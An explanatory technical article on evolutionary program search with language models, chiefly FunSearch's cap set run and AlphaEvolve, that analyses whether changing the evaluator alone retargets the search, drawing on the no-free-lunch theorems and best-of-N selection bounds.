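# Evolutionary program search with language models and external evaluators: what sets its goal and where its competence comes from

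## How the search loop works

Evolutionary program search with language models finds computer programs that score well on a measurable task. A language model writes candidate programs, a separate program runs and scores each one, and the best go into the model's next prompt as material to improve on. This cycle repeats from a hundred to a few million times. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known systems, FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and researchers have used them to find mathematical objects, scheduling rules and faster code. The method needs a problem whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find.

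A person can rewrite the scoring code in an afternoon, but it is less clear that the search is a general optimizer that will pursue whatever the new code rewards. The candidates come from a model that already has strong habits from its training, and people decide beforehand which part of a program the model may change. How much of the goal and the skill comes from the scoring code, the model and these human decisions is disputed, and settling the dispute requires knowing fairly exactly where each one enters the loop. A single FunSearch run, though now old, shows nearly all of this.

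### The cap set problem and its skeleton

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) describes a search for large cap sets. A cap set is made of strings of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians call these strings vectors and write the space of all of them as Z₃ⁿ. Vectors are added digit by digit, dropping multiples of three. A set of vectors is a cap set if no three different members add up to all zeros, which means geometrically that no three lie on a line. In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 22 would break it, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 33, which counts as 00. A cap set in two dimensions can have at most four vectors.

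The task is to find the largest cap set in n dimensions, and mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which is too large to try every possibility. A computer can check a proposed answer very quickly.

FunSearch does not ask the model for a list of vectors. It searches for a short program that produces the list, and the researchers wrote most of that program themselves. In condensed form it looks like this:

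```
def evaluate(vectors, n):        # scores the result
    return len(vectors) if is_cap_set(vectors, n) else None

def solve(n):                    # skeleton: never changes
    ranked = sorted(all_vectors(n), key=lambda v: priority(v, n))
    cap = []
    for v in reversed(ranked):   # highest priority first
        if fits(v, cap):
            cap.append(v)
    return cap

def priority(element, n):        # the only part that evolves
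    return 0.0
```

The *skeleton* is the fixed, human-written part of a program that surrounds the part the search may change. Here it is a greedy procedure that goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest, adds each one that keeps the set legal, and never removes one. The model rewrites only `priority(element, n)`, the function that sets this order by giving each vector a number.

The *seed program* is the program the search starts from. In this run, its `priority` function returns 0 for every vector, so all vectors tie and the greedy procedure runs backwards through the list. If the list is in counting order, the procedure ends up with exactly the vectors that contain no 0, because any vector with a 0 completes a line with two vectors already in the set. There are 2ⁿ vectors without a 0, so even this trivial program yields a cap set of size 256 in dimension 8, a little over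 half the record at the time.

The *evaluator* is the program that runs a candidate and returns a score or rejects the candidate as invalid. For cap sets, it runs the skeleton with the new `priority` function inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) and passes the resulting set to `evaluate`. That function returns the number of vectors if the set is a cap set and `None` if it is not. If a run tests several dimensions, an aggregate such as the mean combines the sizes into one score. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives limits of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for this problem. In its pseudocode, a candidate also fails if it merely calls one of the earlier functions in its prompt.

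With this skeleton, the `None` branch is almost never needed. The greedy loop adds a vector only if the result is still a cap set, so any `priority` function that finishes and returns ordinary numbers produces a cap set, however poor its ranking. Candidates fail here by crashing or running out of time, and the scores of the rest depend only on the size of the set they build.

### One turn of the loop

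The *archive* is the stored population of scored programs from which the system builds later prompts. FunSearch divides it into ten subpopulations, called islands, which each start with a copy of the seed program and evolve separately. Within an island, it groups programs into clusters by their exact results, so two programs that reach the same cap set size in every tested dimension share a cluster, however different their code. FunSearch first draws a cluster, and a thousand near-copies of a mediocre function with the same results make their cluster no more likely to be drawn than a single copy would.

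A turn begins with a random choice of island, each being equally likely. The system then draws k = 2 programs from that island, by a rule that Romera-Paredes and colleagues set out in their Methods. It first draws clusters. If cluster i has score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), with T = T₀ · (1 − (c mod N) / N)

where c is the number of programs on the island so far, T₀ is 0.1 and N is 30,000. T is a temperature: the lower it is, the more the draw concentrates on the top scores. It starts at 0.1, sinks towards zero as the island fills, and jumps back up after every 30,000 programs.

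With these settings, the draw mostly picks the best one or two clusters. At T = 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn. If the score is a mean over two dimensions, one extra vector in one of them raises the score by half a point, which still makes the cluster about 150 times as likely to be drawn. Variety therefore has to come mainly from the separation of the islands and the randomness of the model's output.

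The system then picks one program from each selected cluster, with a preference for short ones. The paper computes this preference from normalised lengths in characters, again using an exponential and a temperature, here fixed at 1. The printed formula divides by a negative number and would favour long programs, but the surrounding text and the pseudocode heading both describe a preference for short ones, so this looks like a sign error. Nothing in `evaluate` refers to length, so the preference comes from how programs are sampled from the archive rather than from their scores.

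The search then puts the two programs into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. They are named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and a one-line description labels the second as an improved version of the first. After them comes the header of `priority_v2`, described as an improved version of `priority_v1`, with no body. The model fills in the missing body, as a code model would complete an unfinished file. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. They used two examples because two worked better than one, with diminishing returns beyond that. Having two also lets the model combine ideas from both.

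The prompt opens with a line stating that the file finds large cap sets, and it keeps the description of what a priority is for, but it omits the functions `solve` and `evaluate` and the programs' scores. The model's only information about quality is which two programs were selected and which of them comes second.

The *proposal model* is the language model that writes new candidate programs, usually by changing earlier ones. FunSearch used Codey, a code model that Google built on its PaLM 2 family, without training it further on the cap set problem or changing its weights during the search. Each prompt yields four samples. The model's *proposal distribution* is its probability of writing each possible program given a prompt, and the loop can shift that distribution only by changing the prompt.

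The evaluator runs each of the four samples. The system discards those that fail on every test input and returns the rest to the island that supplied their prompt. Each returned sample joins the cluster of programs with the same combination of results, or starts a new cluster if that combination has not occurred on that island before.

The system also runs a slower cycle. Every four hours it ranks the ten islands by their best program, deletes everything on the worst five, and restarts each of those with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This lets the search escape dead ends, where a population has filled up with programs that no small change improves. In a single large archive, a family of such programs could take over permanently. With islands, a stuck population wastes at most its own share of the computing time until the next reset.

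Like FunSearch, genetic programming, which John Koza and others developed in the early 1990s, evolves programs by mutation, recombination and selection. But its users have to define the allowed mutations by hand, usually separately for each problem. In FunSearch, a language model instead proposes changes that resemble the edits of human programmers.

### What the run cost and what it found

FunSearch runs three kinds of process asynchronously: one archive, 15 samplers that query the model, and about 150 evaluators on ordinary processors (the supplement lists 140). It makes sense to have more evaluators than samplers, because testing a function can take far longer than writing it, and ordinary processors are cheap. The published results took on the order of a million samples. For a related problem that needed two million, the supplement estimates two days of computing and a cost of $800 to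 $1,400, using the open model StarCoder instead of Codey.

| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed program (2ⁿ, calculated as above) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best known before FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

In dimensions 3 to 7, the search matched the best known cap set sizes. In dimension 8 it beat the record, finding a set of 512 vectors where the previous best had 496. The older construction combined cap sets from lower dimensions in an intricate way, but nobody had given FunSearch a method for combining them. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, an even chance of reaching it at least once would take about 24 runs. Other problems in the same paper were much easier, and on some of them every run beat the earlier best.

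The winning `priority` function is a few dozen lines long. It counts zeros, multiplies the score by odd-looking constants, and checks whether digits in mirrored positions agree, the second with the last, the third with the second-last, and so on. Because the result was a program, the researchers could read it. They used this mirrored pattern, which they called reflections, as a clue and worked out by hand an explicit construction of the set as four blocks of 128 vectors. The first block holds exactly half of the 256 vectors that contain no 0. If the calculation above is right, the empty seed program builds exactly those 256 vectors, so the evolved program did better partly by leaving out half of them.

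Codey dates from 2023, and this kind of search now needs far fewer samples. AlphaEvolve's developers say it needs thousands, where FunSearch needed millions, and a later open system reached a new best result on a circle-packing problem with 150. These figures come from the systems' own developers and from different problems, so they don't give an exact rate of progress.

### AlphaEvolve

The successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), keeps the cycle and expands nearly every part of it. The paper presents the system as a general coding agent and reports new mathematical constructions and savings in Google's own computing systems.

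FunSearch evolved one Python function of perhaps 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Users add special comments to mark one or more blocks of a file that may change. The code outside these blocks is the skeleton. The code initially inside them is the seed program, which must run but can consist of functions that return constants. The model usually returns a list of edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement, but it can also rewrite a short block entirely.

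This lets the user choose, before the loop starts, between two kinds of code to evolve, a choice the cap set run did not offer. The code can build a solution directly, as `priority` helps to do, or it can search for one, with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits problems with highly symmetric solutions and that search suits the rest.

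AlphaEvolve's prompts can also hold more than FunSearch's. FunSearch showed the model two bare functions, while AlphaEvolve can include several earlier programs with their actual scores and outputs, written instructions, equations, and even research papers. The model can also suggest its own instructions, which then evolve in a separate archive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that users provide a plain-language statement of the goal along with the initial program, and that this statement goes into the prompt. The model therefore receives a far more detailed written description of the goal than FunSearch's one line about large cap sets.

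The system uses two models instead of one, which were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro at the time of the white paper. Flash, the smaller and faster model, generates many suggestions, and Pro occasionally contributes better ones.

Evaluation changed the most. The user's `evaluate` function now returns a set of named scores, and the system tries to raise all of them. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when only one of the scores matters. They guess that programs that do well on different scores tend to be built differently, and that the model makes more varied proposals when its prompt contains a mixture of them. If they are right, a secondary score helps partly by changing which programs go into the prompt.

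The evaluator can also test candidates in stages, starting with small, easy cases and running more computationally demanding ones only if the early results are promising. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch, so it can use on the order of 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, whereas FunSearch needed tests that finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. When a desirable quality is hard to put into code, such as the simplicity of a program, a separate language-model call can grade it, and the grade is either used alongside the other scores or used to reject candidates. With this option on, the evaluator includes a language model as well as ordinary software.

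The archive combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that groups candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual program can stay in the archive without being the best overall. The white paper gives few details about the archive and no equivalent of FunSearch's sampling formula.

### Open versions and smaller loops

Google has since made AlphaEvolve a commercial product. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers provide working code and their own metrics for improving it. Researchers outside Google mostly use open systems.

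The earliest of these is *OpenEvolve* (2025), which appeared within days of the AlphaEvolve white paper. It stands out for its attempt to rebuild AlphaEvolve's architecture faithfully in public code, and its announcement includes two replicated examples.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which describes the system behind the 150-sample result, focuses on wasting fewer attempts. The system filters new programs before they reach the evaluator. The filter converts the changeable part of each program into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compares that list with those of the programs already on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, for example 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different before the system runs it. The system also learns during a run which of several language models to call. It favors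 a model more when that model's programs beat both their parent and the seed program, and large gains count disproportionately more than small ones.

GEPA, also from 2025, applies the loop to text, mainly the prompts of other AI systems. It chooses parents from the candidates that score best on at least one test example, even if their average score is poor.

Later work has varied the remaining parts of the loop. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) replaces the single model call with a coding agent that edits the program on its own and can consult the archive as it works. The agent does far more between evaluations than a single call does, but the evaluator still scores only the resulting program.

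*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reduces the loop to one script. It makes one model call per iteration, has no islands, and keeps only the best program, whereas FunSearch kept an archive. It reports that this setup broke ten records for $28 on Packomania, a public table of the best known packings.

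## What it means to retarget a search by changing its score

*Retargeting* a search means making it pursue a different goal by changing only its goal input. Classical optimizers, such as hill climbers, are the usual example of searches that allow this. A classical optimizer takes an objective function f that gives every candidate x a number, and returns an x for which f(x) is high. Its code contains nothing about what f measures. For example, a hill climber for delivery routes starts from some route, tries small changes and keeps those that lower the total distance. If the user replaces distance with road tolls, the same code searches for routes with lower tolls.

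In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the evaluator takes the place of f. The greedy skeleton in the cap set run adds every vector that still fits, so it always ends with a complete cap set, meaning one to which no more vectors can be added. Complete cap sets come in many sizes, and a mathematician might want a small one. To search for one, a user would make `evaluate` return `-len(vectors)` instead of `len(vectors)` and change nothing else. If the search can be retargeted the way a hill climber can, this change is enough to direct it toward small complete cap sets.

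### An informal and a formal definition

The LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) informally defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on that goal. The search is retargetable because a user can give it a different goal, as a route finder accepts any start and destination on its map. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem.

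This definition doesn't require a particular search method. johnswentworth wrote the post partly to argue against the idea that search means "babble and prune", that is, producing whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. That method becomes hopeless when good plans are a tiny fraction of all plans, so efficient searches use heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. johnswentworth argues that these searches can still be retargeted because good heuristics depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal, although a rule that helps with one goal may be useless for another. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, wherever they end. There are also general ways to make new heuristics, such as ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide.

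Commenters had objected to this under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an earlier post by the same writer. One comment argues that much of the chess program Stockfish's speed comes from heuristics for recognising winning moves, which would be useless for maximising the number of pawns on the board. Another points out that if a system considers ten plans, or even a million, the outcome depends mostly on which plans it generates. This second objection applies directly to evolutionary program search, whose outer loop generates candidates with a language model and then prunes them.

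Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define the property formally. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ picks an outcome from the set A. The parameter can be a list with a value for each outcome, and a permutation φ shuffles these values among the outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

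if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

Their running example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. If death has value 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a procedure that maximises value picks death. If the values of death and the cherry are swapped, it picks the cherry, so it is retargetable from death to fruit. A procedure that always picks death, regardless of the values, is not retargetable.

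This definition is too weak for judging program search, because a procedure that ignores the values and picks one of the three endings at random also satisfies it. That procedure lands on fruit two times in three under every θ, so the "if" part never applies and the condition holds trivially. Including it does no harm for Turner and Tadepalli's purpose, which was to prove that many kinds of decision-maker end up in the larger set of outcomes under most settings. But a user who changes an evaluator wants the result to follow the new score.

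Their paper also shows why retargeting depends on the algorithm's skill. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards for items in other rooms could not change its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN cannot be retargeted away from the first room, but they expect Go-Explore, which explores far better, can be. Changing the score in program search has the same limitation, since an evaluator can reward only programs the model has written.

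### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even a classical optimizer does not pursue every objective equally well. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that, averaged over all possible objectives, any two search algorithms perform the same. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a compact statement. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Let Y(f, m, a) be the sequence of scores that algorithm a obtains in its first m evaluations of objective f, and let c be any measure of performance that depends only on this sequence, such as the best score so far. Then for any two algorithms a and b and any performance level k,

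#{f : c(Y(f, m, a)) = k} = #{f : c(Y(f, m, b)) = k}

where # counts objectives. Whatever level a reaches on some number of objectives, b reaches on equally many.

The theorem has three main conditions. The search must be black-box, meaning its only information about f is the scores of candidates it has tried. Repeated evaluations of the same candidate do not count. The average must give every possible objective equal weight. Finiteness matters less, as Wolpert and Macready note, because anything on a digital computer is finite.

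A case with four candidates shows why the theorem holds. Suppose one candidate scores 1 and the others score 0, and each of the four is equally likely to be the winner. Whatever order an algorithm tries them in, it is equally likely to find the winner on the first, second, third or fourth attempt, so it needs 2.5 attempts on average. A score of 0 rules out one candidate but doesn't show which of the others is the winner. Averaged over all objectives, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending.

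Real problems are not like this, and later work established exactly when the theorem applies. Equal performance holds on a set of equally likely objectives if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any objective's scores among the candidates always gives another objective in the set. Igel and Toussaint show that quite mild assumptions break this closure, such as a limit on how sharply scores can differ between neighbouring candidates.

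The closure fails for programs because renaming a variable changes a program's text but not what it computes. Any sensible evaluator gives both versions the same score, whereas most shufflings would give them different scores. In a related result, Poli, Graff and McPhee (2009) prove in *Free lunches for function and program induction* that, for a variety of practical problems, the algorithms that search for functions or programs are not all equally good under every measure of performance.

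So some program searches can be better than others, but the theorem does not show which. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes performance as an inner product between two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each objective. An algorithm performs well if it suits the objectives that are likely to occur. Knowing only that some objectives are more likely than others does not justify any particular algorithm. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues, however, that generic algorithms may already be specialised to the problems people care about, and that researchers can often use them without a separate justification for each problem. Despite this difference, both papers attribute an algorithm's success to its fit with the problems.

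Hill climbing, for example, works when small changes to a candidate usually make small changes to its score. If a user replaces f with an objective that scatters scores at random, the same code still runs but does no better than guessing. The theorem also makes perfect retargetability less attractive than it sounds. A black-box search that performed equally well under every shuffling of its scores would perform only as well as blind search on each of them, unless it had time to try every candidate. Any search that beats blind guessing on some objectives must do worse than blind guessing on others, so how cleanly a search can be retargeted is a matter of degree and depends on the range of goals considered.

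This range is hard to describe when a language model proposes the programs, because it depends on the model's *prior*, which is what the model tends to propose before it receives any score. The prior comes from training on an enormous amount of text and code, and nobody can write it down as a short, checkable condition like "neighbours have similar scores".

### Two channels for one goal

Most evolutionary program searches also fail the black-box condition, because their prompts contain information about the goal. FunSearch's prompt includes one line about large cap sets, while AlphaEvolve's users write fuller statements. The goal therefore affects the search through both a *selection channel*, the scores that determine which programs are kept, and a *description channel*, the prompt, which describes the goal to the model.

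A new task usually changes both the score and the prompt. Someone who switches from cap sets to packing boxes writes a new evaluator and a new description, with new function names. If the search then finds good packings, this does not show that the new score redirected it. The model may have written decent packing programs because the prompt asked for them, and the evaluator may only have picked the best. Solving many different problems with one system shows that the system as a whole is flexible, which is a weaker claim than that the score alone steers the search.

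To separate the effects of the score and the prompt, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. In FunSearch, putting a minus sign on the score in `evaluate` does this. The prompt would still mention large cap sets while selection rewarded small ones, so any movement towards small sets would have to come from selection. A milder version removes the stated goal from the prompt and gives the functions neutral names, so that the prompt favours neither goal. The reverse experiment keeps the evaluator and rewrites the prompt's description. If the results change a lot, much of the search's direction came from the prompt.

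The separation is never fully complete, because selected programs go into the next prompt as examples. In FunSearch this still counts as selection, since the examples are included only because of their scores. AlphaEvolve weakens the separation further by including the scores in the prompt. A model that receives three programs with their sizes can infer whether larger or smaller is better, and if the number has a descriptive name, the model can infer the task too.

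### What one round of selection can do

For a single round, we can calculate exactly how far selection can move the results without any help from the description. *Repeated sampling*, also called best-of-N, means drawing N independent candidates from one fixed prompt and keeping the best. Let q(y) be the probability density with which the model writes program y, s(y) its score, and F(t) the probability that a single draw scores at most t. Suppose for now that scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur.

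For y to win, one of the N draws must produce y and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces it, so the winner has the density

q_N(y) = N · F(s(y))^(N−1) · q(y)

The resulting density is the model's own density q(y) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the score. With N = 64, a program better than 99% of the model's output becomes about 34 times as likely, while a program of median quality has almost no chance of being selected. Since F is never greater than 1, the factor is never greater than N, so 64 draws cannot make any program more than 64 times as likely as it was in a single draw.

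The usual measure of how far selection moves the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(q_N(y)/q(y)) over the winners. To calculate it, write u for F(s(y)), the fraction of the model's output that scores no higher than y. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner, it is the largest of N such numbers, and the average of ln u is then −1/N. The ratio of the two densities is N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is

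ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a result in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For N = 64, the result is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For N = 1,000,000, roughly the number of samples behind FunSearch's published results, it is 13.8 − 1.0, or about 12.8 nats. The larger batch has 15,625 times as many samples but adds less than 10 nats.

Even these figures are upper bounds. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that earlier papers were wrong to treat the formula as exact for language models, whose possible outputs are discrete. The formula is close to the true divergence only when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in N draws. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better one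 every time, so the divergence stays below ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however large N is, while the formula grows without limit.

Beirami and colleagues assume that no two outputs have the same reward, which is unrealistic for programs. Cap set sizes, for example, are whole numbers, and many programs reach the same one. The extreme case is an evaluator that returns only pass or fail. If one program in ten passes, even unlimited sampling only removes the nine in ten that fail. This changes the output distribution by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and leaves the relative probabilities of the passing programs unchanged.

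The same arithmetic shows how long a rare program takes to appear. If the model writes it with probability p on each draw, the average wait is 1/p draws. The chance of having it after N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 63% when N = 1/p. A program with a probability of one in a million takes about a million draws, and one with a probability of one in a trillion is out of reach of any run described so far. As long as the prompt stays the same, the evaluator can identify the program once it appears but does not affect when it appears.

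Igel and Toussaint give a baseline for blind search. If n of the |X| candidates are good enough, an algorithm that never repeats a candidate needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations to find one, averaged over all objectives with n such candidates. This is roughly one divided by the share of good candidates. A language model improves on this baseline only if it writes good programs much more often than their share of all possible programs would suggest. A new score helps little if it rewards programs that the model hardly ever writes.

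### Why feeding winners back changes the sum

So far we have assumed a fixed prompt, but the evolutionary loop puts winners into the next prompt, which changes q itself. Suppose a target program differs from the seed program by three changes, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of making each. Making all three at once would take about a billion draws. If each change improves the score, however, the archive can keep a program with the first change, and the next prompt shows it to the model, which then has to find only the second. Finding the three changes one at a time takes about 1,000 draws each, or 3,000 in total.

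The divergence adds up similarly. One batch of 3,000 draws allows about 7.0 nats of selection. Three successive batches of 1,000 allow up to 5.9 nats each, or 17.7 in total, measured against a chain of three draws without selection.

Selection can in principle carry a search very far from the model's initial habits, but only if two conditions hold along the way. First, the intermediate programs must score better than the ones they replace, or at least survive in the archive, so it helps to have a score that ranks partial solutions. Second, the model must be more likely to write the next improvement with the winner in its prompt than it was before. The evaluator does not control this second condition. If the model rewrites a strange but high-scoring program in a more familiar style, as if correcting a mistake, the next round starts from where the last one did.

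### Three tests of clean retargeting

These results suggest three ways to test whether changing the evaluator redirects an evolutionary program search as cleanly as changing the objective function redirects a classical optimizer.

Retargeting a search by changing its score means changing only the score and leaving the model, the prompt's description of the goal, the skeleton, the seed program and the archive settings as they were. If the user also had to rewrite the skeleton to make the new goal reachable, some of the redirection came from the user. By this standard, most published successes on new problems do not count as retargeting through the score.

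For competence to carry over, the search has to become good at the new goal, and a slight drift towards it is not enough. Raw scores cannot settle this, since one goal may be harder than another. A fair comparison gives the search and a baseline, such as blind search or an optimizer built for the new goal, the same number of evaluations and checks whether the search keeps its advantage. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out an advantage on every conceivable goal, so the test needs a stated range of goals. For the cap set example, a modest range would include small complete cap sets as well as large ones.

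*No other preference shows in the result.* An *implicit objective* is a preference among programs that comes from the proposal model rather than the evaluator. Best-of-N always allows one, because two programs with the same score keep the relative odds that the model gave them. Classical optimizers don't pass this test perfectly either. A hill climber tends to return a peak near its starting point, even when other peaks are equally high. How serious such a preference is depends on what the user cares about but left out of the score. A preference for short variable names is harmless, but a preference for familiar methods could keep the search from finding the best programs under the new score, and the search would then fail the test of competence as well.

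## The view that the evaluator sets the goal

On the simplest account of these systems, the loop is a general optimizer over programs. The user supplies a score, selection favors programs that score higher, and the language model is an interchangeable source of variation. To get a different result, the user writes a different `evaluate` function. The overview diagram in the AlphaEvolve white paper shows the same division of work, where a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". Novikov and colleagues also call AlphaEvolve model-agnostic, but say it performs better as the underlying model improves.

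There is a good case for this view, because nothing in the loop refers to a particular task and nobody trains the model on the problem beforehand. The goal often fits into a few lines of code, as it did in the cap set run. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as applicable to any domain that can be expressed as a program and evaluated automatically.

Some evidence also suggests that the model is replaceable. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system of the same kind that also works with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But it differs from AlphaEvolve in more than its model, so this comparison can't show how much the model matters.

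### What one loop has achieved

The main evidence for the view is the range of scores that AlphaEvolve has improved. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they cannot be applied recursively to large matrices divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. AlphaEvolve's method can, so the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows as n^2.792 (the exponent is log₄ 48) instead of n^2.807.

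The model found this method by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each reduce an error. The evaluator ran every candidate program from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and the share of starts that reached it. A program could therefore score better by becoming more reliable, even before it set a record. The successful program took 15 mutations to evolve. In total, AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes.

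However, the researchers set the goal through both the score (the selection channel) and the prompt (the description channel). The evaluator rounds the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers so that the result is exact, and the researchers also asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt.

The result also shows that the search optimizes the score as the evaluator defines it. The evaluator counted each complex multiplication as one, and by that count the search succeeded, with a method that uses 48. But Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. He calculates that for matrices of real numbers, the new method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are complex, while Strassen's method needs 49.

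Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. One improvement was to the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

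Google applied the same loop to its own computing systems. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, its free processors are stranded, because it can't accept another job. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines for each job, and a simulator scored the candidates on past workloads. The winning function was short:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

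Here c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c = m. The function therefore favours machines on which the job would use the same fraction of the free processor capacity and the free memory, which helps to avoid leaving one unusable because the other has run out. According to Google, the function recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

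For another task, the score was the running time of a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware. The researchers used half of the matrix shapes they had collected for the search and the other half for testing. They report an average speedup of 23% and a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* adds that AlphaEvolve was given no hardware details and relied only on measured running times. If so, the selection channel supplied information that the prompt did not. The model may still have learned a good deal about such chips in training.

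Davis finds the engineering results impressive but says Google has published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. The Borg and kernel results also both depended on a code skeleton that protects correctness. In Borg, the evolved function only ranks machines that can run the job, and changing the tile size does not change what a kernel computes. The evaluators could mainly measure efficiency because people had already built the rest of the goal into other parts of the system.

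### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reports the widest published test, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 solved and unsolved problems from the mathematical literature. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

The study used AlphaEvolve in two main modes. In search mode, it evolved time-limited search programs like those in the white paper. In generalizer mode, it evolved a single program that had to work for every problem size n, and the evaluator averaged the program's performance over a range of sizes. Search mode produced better constructions for a fixed size. Generalizer mode was harder, but it could yield a formula that mathematicians can read and prove.

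A group of related problems in the study comes closest to retargeting by score. Each concerns the shape produced by combining a function with a shifted copy of itself. In one, the goal is to keep the highest peak as low as possible, and AlphaEvolve reduced the best known value from 1.5099 to 1.5032. In another, the goal is to make the result as close as possible to a flat plateau, and a quick experiment raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two more problems allow the function to take negative values. Another quick experiment with the same setup lowered those records from 1.4993 to 1.4688 and from 1.4581 to 1.4557. The researchers could reuse most of their work even though the goals differed.

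Users can apparently write a first evaluator quickly even when finding the right one takes much longer. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. They expect that an equivalent traditional setup would take significantly longer without prior knowledge or code, but they did not measure this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes subject experts who worked over many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

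### From research system to product

In December 2025, Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for outside customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). In May 2026, the AlphaEvolve team wrote in an account of the system's first year that it "is rapidly becoming a versatile, general-purpose system". They credit it with reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, producing quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and helping a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These are the company's claims, and the team mentions no failed applications. If the claims are correct, they answer one of Davis's criticisms from 2025, that there was no evidence of AlphaEvolve being useful for science outside mathematics.

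The general release followed in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, write that users need "only two core inputs", a seed program and an evaluator. The evaluator can run on the customer's own computers and sends back only scores. This division of labour almost exactly matches the view. But they also tell users to provide a problem definition and background knowledge, so the product receives a description of the problem as well as the scores.

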